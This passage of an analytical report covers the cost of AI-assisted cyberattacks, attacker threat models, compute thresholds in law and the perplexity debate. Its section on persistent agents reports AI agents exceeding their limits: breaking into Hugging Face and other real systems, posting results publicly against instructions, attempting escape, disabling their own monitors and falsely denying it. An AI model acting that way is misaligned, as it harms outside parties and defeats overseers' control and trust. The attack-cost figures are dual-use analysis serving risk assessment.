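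A model could still make a person more persistent. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group probably got further through the intermediate steps of each task. The advice may have been better, or the participants may have kept going because they always had something else to try. Counting each person's attempts at each step would help separate these explanations. Success in fewer attempts would point to better advice, and more attempts with the same success rate would point to greater persistence.

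### Who runs the next experiment

Professional scientists report a similar bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The survey relies on self-reports, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as losing laboratory staff. But the result is what one would expect if AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

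Automation could let the model supply more of the persistence. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments and used the results to choose the next ones, and the project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. OpenAI argues that iteration is the main bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove that bottleneck.

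This project had advantages that bench troubleshooting often lacks. The aim was to lower a cost, so every experiment produced a number that the model could compare with the last one, and machines did the physical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant" and says the experiments still take time and money. A model in such a laboratory can keep trying without a person patiently working beside it, but the equipment limits how fast it can run each batch, and the laboratory's owner can stop it.

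## What it implies for threat models

The fourth premise of the budget argument is that hostile actors can afford the budget and tolerate the failures. Testing it requires a threat model, an account of who might do harm, with what means and against what target. The actor might be a gang with a few thousand dollars and a downloaded model that will extort any company that pays ransoms, or an intelligence service that wants one ministry's email. An agent that succeeds in 2% of its attempts could be very useful to the gang, which can try many companies, but almost useless to the intelligence service, which has only one target.

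### What one success costs

Evaluators usually report how often a model succeeds and leave out what the attempts cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that this can make an affordable attack look like a remote possibility. Irregular recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so

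expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular gives figures for a leading model of late 2025 on two of its private hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Runs per success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | 59 | $224 |
| Moving between machines and exploiting a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | 24 | $965 |

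Both success rates look low, but Irregular would treat a challenge as practically solved once the cost per success is manageable, because an attacker can pay for more runs.

These costs are averages, and an attacker who budgets for the average has about a 64% chance of succeeding. A 95% chance takes about three times as much money, roughly $670 for the first challenge and $2,850 for the second.

Failed runs account for nearly all the cost. On the second challenge, a successful run cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue to its limit of 1,000 turns. If no success needed more than $10, an attacker who stopped every run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, a quarter of Irregular's figure.

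Rare successes also make the estimate imprecise. Irregular does not give the number of runs. If the 1.7% came from, for example, two successes in 118 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.2% to 6%, which would put the cost per success between about $60 and $1,900.

If every run fails, the formula divides by zero. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. After n failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, and therefore that the cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. That minimum is about $3,300 for the $10,000 task and 67 cents for the $2 task.

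### Who can pay, and who would bother

Irregular thinks groups with limited money can afford attacks that cost $100 or even $1,000. By that standard, some of the harder attacks in earlier sections were close to affordable in spring 2026. For example, Mythos Preview's browser exploits cost about $1,400 each.

The much higher figure for The Last Ones, about $42,000 per success, is probably far too high. Breunig's calculation works out at $125 per million tokens, but an agent uses most of its tokens to reread text, and developers charge much less for that than for writing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview cost ten times as much, a run would cost $850 and each success about $2,800.

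A criminal who can afford an attack may still have an easier way to make money. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that opportunistic attackers do well with flaws that are years old. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-day vulnerabilities and expected attackers to avoid extra work unless forced. Before these attackers switch to new exploits, therefore, new exploits have to become cheaper to use than old ones, or defenders have to fix the old flaws.

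Criminals may get more from AI by using it for routine work. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argues that AI can turn rare expertise into something average criminals can buy. It describes a criminal who used Claude to explore networks, steal passwords, choose which data to take and decide how much money to demand. These steps take a lot of patient work but no brilliant exploits, and an agent can repeat them for victim after victim. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to carry out a whole attack.

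### Falling prices and open-weight models

The expected cost per success can fall because runs get cheaper or succeed more often. A new model that costs half as much per run and succeeds twice as often cuts that cost to a quarter. Irregular suggests that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year. At that rate, its $965 challenge would cost less than $10 after two years, even if models got no better at solving it.

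AISI's price comparison shows how quickly the cost of matching an older model can fall. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had seven months earlier. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the average cost was $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Opus.

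DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the leading models. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if the model kept failing at the same step. The fall in price is clearest for tasks that both models can already do.

The lag between open and closed models also depends on the task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on the long ranges. AISI cautioned that these results did not show how soon open models would match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later measured the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 using a combined score for hacking ability.

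GLM-5.3 has already done work that Irregular's low-budget attackers might pay for. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the model wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so it did not have to find the flaws itself.

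Nobody can cut off a person running a downloaded model, so AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Current estimates put the lag at about half a year.

### When a failure ends the search

Cost per success is the right measure only if the attacker can try again after a failure. This is true of the offline searches Heelan describes, but not of a search on a live network, where one wrong step can end the operation.

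To see how much this matters, let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, ends in detection with probability (1 − p)q, or leaves the attacker free to continue. With unlimited tokens, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failures and that the defenders change nothing until they detect one.

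| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Attempts succeed 1% of the time | Attempts succeed 10% of the time | Attempts succeed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% | 67% |

If failed attempts do the attacker no harm, a better model only saves money. If half of them end the operation, the best model in the table is more than 30 times as likely to succeed as the worst, and extra tokens cannot close the gap. Even a small chance of detection greatly hinders an attacker who relies on many cheap attempts, so detecting failed attacks becomes more valuable to defenders as those attacks become cheaper to repeat.

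Most intrusions mix offline and live search, and Heelan's QuickJS experiment covered only the offline part. An attacker can move some of the live search offline by building a copy of the target's systems and practising on it. To build the copy, the attacker has to know what the target runs, and finding that out may itself take a risky search.

Better models may also succeed often enough to need few attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, the range with stronger security that AISI reported on in December. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. Nobody was defending it, so we can use the result to estimate p but not q.

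### A criminal, a state and a novice

Suppose three attackers each have a model that succeeds in 4.16% of attempts, as in Irregular's second challenge. A criminal gang spends $10,000 on attempts against many companies. An intelligence service thinks it can try three times to enter one ministry's network before somebody notices. A novice in a laboratory can make one attempt a week for ten weeks.

| | Criminal gang | Intelligence service | Laboratory novice |
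|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 250 | 3 | 10 |
| Likely result | About 10 successes | 12% chance of success | 35% chance of success |
| Main cost of a failure | Tokens | Possibly the whole operation | A week's work and materials |
| What would help most | Lower prices | A more reliable model | Practical skill and faster feedback |

The intelligence service may have far more money than the gang, but it can't buy a fourth attempt. To have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, it would need a model that succeeds about 54% of the time. Irregular also notes that a failure can cause legal or political trouble, or lead the target to strengthen its defences. For such an attacker, the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

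States don't always attack this way. An intelligence service looking for new flaws in a widely used operating system can search offline, and can probably outspend any gang. Irregular sees a bigger change among less skilled attackers. Skilled, well-funded groups can already attack carefully chosen targets, but AI might let people who lacked that skill carry out complex attacks on many targets at once.

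Tokens are a small part of a novice's costs. If an attempt uses $100 of tokens and $5,000 of time and materials, a tenfold fall in token prices cuts the total by less than 2%. Irregular contrasts cyberattacks with physical attacks, where a failed attempt is more likely to change the target or close off the route. A novice also cannot be copied 250 times, as an AI agent can. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed the longer piece of work, with or without AI.

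The fourth premise is therefore strong for attackers who search offline or will accept any victim, but weak for an attacker with one well-defended target. It is even weaker when each attempt takes someone a week.

### Whether defenders can spend as readily

Defenders can run the same searches on their own software, with some advantages. They don't have to hide, they often have source code that attackers lack, and they can get permission to use the best closed models for security work. Heelan cites Aardvark, an OpenAI project for finding software flaws, in which using more tokens turned up more and better bugs. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to the essay by Schneier, Adkins and Evron.

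But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find 90% of them, independently. The attacker then has about an 85% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If both find 99%, the chance is still 18%.

The defender does much better if both sides use similar models, because those models tend to find the same flaws. An attacker gains nothing from a search that finds only flaws the defender has already fixed. Vlcek argues that shared models will make shallow flaws nearly worthless to sell, and the same overlap favours defenders who search first. An attacker whose model is better, or misses different flaws, would regain the advantage.

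After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get it to users. In Lee's Firefox test, the developers had already found and fixed the flaws, and the exploits worked because users did not yet have the updates. More searching would not have protected those users, who needed the updates delivered faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the browser's user base at more than 200 million.

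Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that some called "Black October". He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain, and expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He thinks the extra people and money going into repairs may be a sign that the system is working. Many of those flaws existed long before anyone disclosed them, so a surge in disclosures can leave software safer in the end, but users are at greater risk until they install the fixes.

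Agents could also help with repairs. Schneier and his co-authors imagine companies that continuously find and fix flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. They call this speculative and note that a customer's own fix might be wrong, break other programs or create disputes over liability. Defenders also have to monitor live systems. In that work, Kassianik and colleagues found that extra budget did little to help the model that made the most searches. Irregular adds that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack it is meant to catch.

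### When an agent does not stop

An agent can also cause harm while working for someone who intends none. The threat model then includes persistence as a disposition, meaning what the agent tends to do when it cannot complete its task by permitted means.

OpenAI encountered this problem in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, while this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way to post its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI paused access to the model, added tests based on such failures and built a monitor that reviews each run as a whole before restoring limited access.

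In July 2026, a much more serious incident began during a test of exploit writing. Some of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents that drew others away from their goal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the incident, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*) that training had made the agents very persistent even when a task looked impossible, as an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were.

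The test was ExploitGym, on which Claude Opus 4.7 had earlier scored poorly, partly because it gave up so soon. An agent that correctly judges a task impossible and stops gets the same zero as one that quits a solvable task too early. Training on tasks scored this way does not reward a model for learning when to stop.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, no cooperation between agents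 and no goal beyond the exercise.

Such accidents become more likely with longer runs and with more runs. If a stuck agent has a 1% chance each hour of overstepping its limits, it has a 29% chance of doing so within 34 hours. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43 such runs. The chance of at least one accident grows with more hours or runs, as pass@k does with more attempts, and one accident can be enough to harm an outsider.

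The evidence does not show that useful persistence has to come with recklessness. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while Mythos 5.1, which is newer and more capable, did so in 33%. In a separate set of tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates come from an automated tester designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

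Developers can train a model to stop when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic gives models some tasks that such an obstacle makes impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get around it. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but didn't use them to train the final version, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the model more usable without them. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake and doubts that they caused much of the laziness. But at the time, it was trying to make its model more persistent and had a commercial reason to remove a source of caution.

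A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions it runs with. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Behaviour in a bare test environment may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a product, and vice versa.

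It is not always clear whether persistence is the cause when an agent misbehaves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October in which OpenAI's agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Clearer limits might be enough to fix excessive zeal, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might also behave well whenever it expects somebody to check.

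Operators may also take a long time to notice an accident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months later. An attacker watches for a success and stops paying for attempts once one comes, but there may be no one watching for an accident, so the agent can continue until it finishes the task or runs out of budget.

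## What it implies for compute thresholds

Several lawmakers have used training compute to define which AI models are dangerous enough to need extra checks, so a model's legal status depends on how much compute its developer used to train it, not on how long anyone runs it afterwards. This works only if the third premise of the budget argument is mostly wrong. If budget mattered more than the model, someone could match a model above the threshold by spending enough on running one below it.

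### Why laws count training compute

For years, models gained abilities fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that this let regulators use training compute as a stand-in for danger and single out a few systems without burdening the rest of the industry. The measure is also convenient because developers can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, whereas they can't test what a model can do until it exists.

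The table gives the legal thresholds as Ord described them in October 2025. It also includes a proposal from MIRI, as Ruiloba Portilla describes it. MIRI is a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra requirements for models with "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus a revenue test | Transparency requirements |
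| Biden's executive order (rescinded) | 10^26 | Reporting requirements |
| MIRI's proposal | 10^22 | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI's proposal | 10^24 | A ban on the training run |

Some models below the EU's compute threshold can already do useful hacking work. By estimates Ruiloba Portilla uses, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120b with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the threshold. In Fort's tests, it was better than the other models at recognising flaws once Fort had picked out the right function. Treating such a model as low-risk because it falls below the threshold assumes that the rest of the job is too hard or too expensive for whoever runs the model.

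### Running a smaller model harder

Ord's first argument is that a developer or user can make up for less training with more inference. For example, Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. The smaller model would fall below both legal thresholds, which the larger one would exceed.

Nobody could afford to serve millions of customers with such heavy inference, but an attacker may need only a few successes. Ord notes that an operator could multiply the compute by 100,000 on just a small number of important tasks. Heavy inference therefore has mixed effects on the danger from stolen or downloadable models. It makes them less attractive to anyone who wants to run them at scale, but it also makes more of them good enough to answer one hazardous question.

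Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping at some point, and heavily trained models benefit from it too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

How worrying Ord's example is depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI examined five techniques for trading one for the other, including repeated attempts and tree search. They estimated that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can make up for using about a tenth as much training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes the reverse trade, in which developers train a smaller model on more data so that each token takes less compute to process. The trade works only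 within a limited range, which Epoch AI puts at "often a few orders of magnitude".

Ord's example uses four orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, a ratio well within that range. The disagreement is therefore about whether inference can keep substituting for training across three orders of magnitude.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace three of training compute when software can easily check solutions and failed attempts do little harm. They expected few economically important tasks to meet these conditions, but named hacking as a possibility. Much of the evidence for the budget argument has since come from hacking tasks that meet both.

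### What the benchmark data show

Ruiloba Portilla checked the exchange rate against public benchmark results in August 2026. Models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

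Both figures agree with Villalobos and Atkinson's range. The difference between them hardly matters for a tenfold gap in training, but it grows with the gap, as the table shows. Each column is based on the assumption that the same rate holds across the whole gap.

| Training compute to make up for | Extra inference at one order for one | At the rate from the token counts | At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | At two orders for one |
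|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 14 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 210 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If an attack costs $1 with a model above a threshold, the same attack would cost $10 to $100 with a model trained on a tenth of the compute, which Irregular thinks groups with limited money could afford. With a thousandth of the compute, it would cost $1,000 to $1 million. A training threshold therefore gives little protection against models just below it but may give a lot against models far below it. Falling prices would reduce that protection every year.

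These estimates may be too high, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens rather than computation, and smaller models use less computation per token. Under a common rule for sizing models, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters. Fourteen times as many tokens would then need only about 4.5 times as much computation. Real models don't always follow this rule. GPT-OSS-120b took nine times as much compute to train as GPT-OSS-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

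Ruiloba Portilla's other findings favour the thresholds. In every half-year period, scores levelled off as token use rose, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget. If both patterns hold generally, training compute limits what a model can achieve at any inference budget, and the third premise is false.

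The two GPT-OSS models make a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every level of effort. It also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage was usually on the harder benchmarks. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gained more on CTFs from each tenfold increase in budget.

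The rest of the data are observational. Most points on the curves come from different models, each using however many tokens its settings led to. A model that uses many tokens and still scores badly may be a poor model, so a curve that flattens does not show how a good model would score with more tokens. Models with more training compute may also have had better data and methods, and outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most closed models.

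The plateaus are also weak evidence about hacking. The four benchmarks behind them cover science questions, competition mathematics, expert exam questions and reasoning about long documents. The 1.6 million tokens appear to be the total for a whole benchmark, which would be about 8,000 for each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. AISI allowed 50 million for a single hacking attempt, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving on CTFs at that limit. An attacker would probably spend a large budget on repeated attempts, checking each one. Ruiloba Portilla left this method out and says it needs further study.

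The finding that more heavily trained models stay ahead is easier to generalize, because the hacking tests found a similar lead for newer models. It is reassuring for training thresholds that large differences between models remain even with a large budget, but there is much less evidence that extra budget stops helping.

### Turning search into insight

Ord's second argument is that developers can use inference to make a better model. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human examples:

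1. A network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning. A search program consulted it thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it a much stronger player.
2. The stronger player played 25,000 games against itself.
3. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games, so it learned to judge immediately what had previously taken a long search.
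4. The search program then used the improved network, and the cycle began again.

After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, so it had retained insight that search produced during training.

If the same cycle works for language models, a developer can turn budget into better models, so the two are no longer alternatives. Ord called this plausible but uncertain. The gains might level off quickly, or each cycle might take too long, and as of October 2025 no developer was known to have used the method successfully on language models. Every game of Go also ends with a clear winner, so the method would probably work best on tasks where a program can check the answers.

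Whether this evades a threshold depends on what the law counts. If a law counted only the final training run, the developer could leave out the compute-heavy search that produced the training data. Ord says the EU Act counts inference used during training, so a large project of this kind would exceed the threshold. But the Act requires oversight only once the company places the model on the EU market, so a company could improve a model a great deal for its own use before any regulator had to know.

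Ruiloba Portilla found signs that such projects are becoming affordable. Models have become cheaper to run because they have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. Neither trend shows that developers are running the cycle, because a company that only wanted to serve its customers cheaply would make the same choices.

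### Other ways to draw the line

The smallest change would be to keep counting training compute but add a lower threshold. Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above about 10^24 if their developers have trained them to use a lot of inference. Most leading models now reason at length, so this would probably lower the threshold to 10^24 for nearly everyone. Ord worries that adding the second threshold would blur a rule whose main attraction is its clarity.

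Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a large budget. They wouldn't need to settle the third premise first, because the test measures the combined effect of the model and the budget. Ord says that the EU AI Act already lets the AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, but that California could not make the change under SB 53. The EU's code of practice also requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.

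Capability tests have become less reliable as the need for them has grown. In November, METR warned in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Regulators could still use a training-compute threshold to decide which models must be tested, so that they don't have to examine every small model in depth.

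A law could also cover companies based on their spending. SB 53 already uses revenue as well as compute. A spending-based law could cover models that a company keeps for internal use, where Ord expects the EU rule to miss progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computation and sort it by purpose. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers.

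This would reveal the inference that a developer uses to produce training data. Dean and Larsen warn that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Much depends on how auditors classify the work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Anthropic has published figures on its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. None of this would cover a criminal who runs a finished model on rented chips.

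A threshold on large-scale inference would not separate a hacking attempt from ordinary business use, although it seems to follow most directly from the budget argument. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. With 100 billion parameters in use, a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's training threshold. Thousands of ordinary businesses use that much, so a limit that covered the attack would cover them too. Raising the limit to exempt them would also exempt the attack, leaving mainly huge projects like OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

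A fixed limit would also become looser over time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times. By these figures, the same amount of compute supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Cloud providers could check who their customers are and what they are running. Training a leading model takes many chips in one place, so few providers need supervision. Inference can run on smaller groups of chips in many places. Ord therefore expects customer checks, monitoring of data centres and controls on chip exports to become less effective as inference matters more. Customer checks might still stop someone who rents thousands of chips for an attack, but they would not affect someone who needs only a few chips and owns them.

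### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring a model by its perplexity rather than by the compute used to train it (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

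According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which is a perplexity of about 2.1, compared with about 2.7 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

Small changes in loss can matter more than they seem to. A model gives a text of d tokens a probability of about e^(−loss × d), so reducing the loss by 0.01 makes a particular 1,000-token text about 22,000 times as likely. If that text is the solution to a problem, its probability is close to the measure of insight suggested by Orseau and colleagues' proof, which is the probability a model gives to a path that works. The benefit is likely to be far smaller in practice, because much of the loss comes from uncertainty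 about wording, and a model can write the same solution in many ways.

Pachocki proposes that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

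Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index.

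| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. Some of that gain may come from the number of tokens used at inference rather than from training alone, because o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer and GPT-4o does not. OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, so a limit on perplexity would miss both the training that teaches a model to reason and the tokens it uses to do so.

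Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. The score has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 but picked up much of the progress in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text set aside for the test.

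Kaplan also warns that companies could change their scores by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. A company that had reached the limit would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic's other worry, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), is that such a company could spend the time finding better ways to train. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. His post also proposes outside evaluators, which neither OpenAI essay does, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping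 Point* (2026).

Perplexity does have one clear advantage over a FLOP count. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so models under a fixed compute threshold keep improving. For this reason, a METR employee considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a personal comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase.

Both sides of this exchange assume that better models drive progress, which is the opposite of the third premise. Pachocki describes other techniques as "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining, while Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning supplies much of it. They disagree about which stage of training to limit, but that disagreement leaves out the attacker who takes a finished model and raises its budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Raising the budget changes neither the model's loss nor its training compute.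 A capability score would show the difference only if testers allowed as many tokens as the attacker would.

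## How evaluations should budget attempts

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, testers have to give it about as many tokens and attempts as the attacker would. Those limits are different for a gang that can try 250 companies and an intelligence service that can try three times, so testers have to choose which attacker they are simulating before they set any limits.

### Start with the actor

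Companies' safety frameworks can leave the attempt budget unspecified. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish. Neither condition sets a budget, so a model that succeeds once in ten runs and one that succeeds once in 10,000 could both fit the wording. Brown proposes updating such frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

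Irregular would base the cutoff on the relevant attacker's resources, with a buffer in case attackers have better agents or cheaper methods than the testers. If a gang would spend $1,000 on a target and might get three times as much from each dollar as the testers do, the test budget should be $3,000.

Evaluators should also account for falling prices, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. If prices fall tenfold a year, as in Irregular's example, $1,000 would buy in two years what $100,000 buys today. A test of an open-weight model should therefore include the amount of computation that actors could afford at any time while the model is in use. If the evaluator records the score at every budget up to the largest, one set of runs can cover both poor and rich actors.

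### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can put an actor's total budget into one long run or divide it among shorter runs. The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues suggests starting with long runs for work with tools, such as exploit writing, and with many short runs for factual questions.

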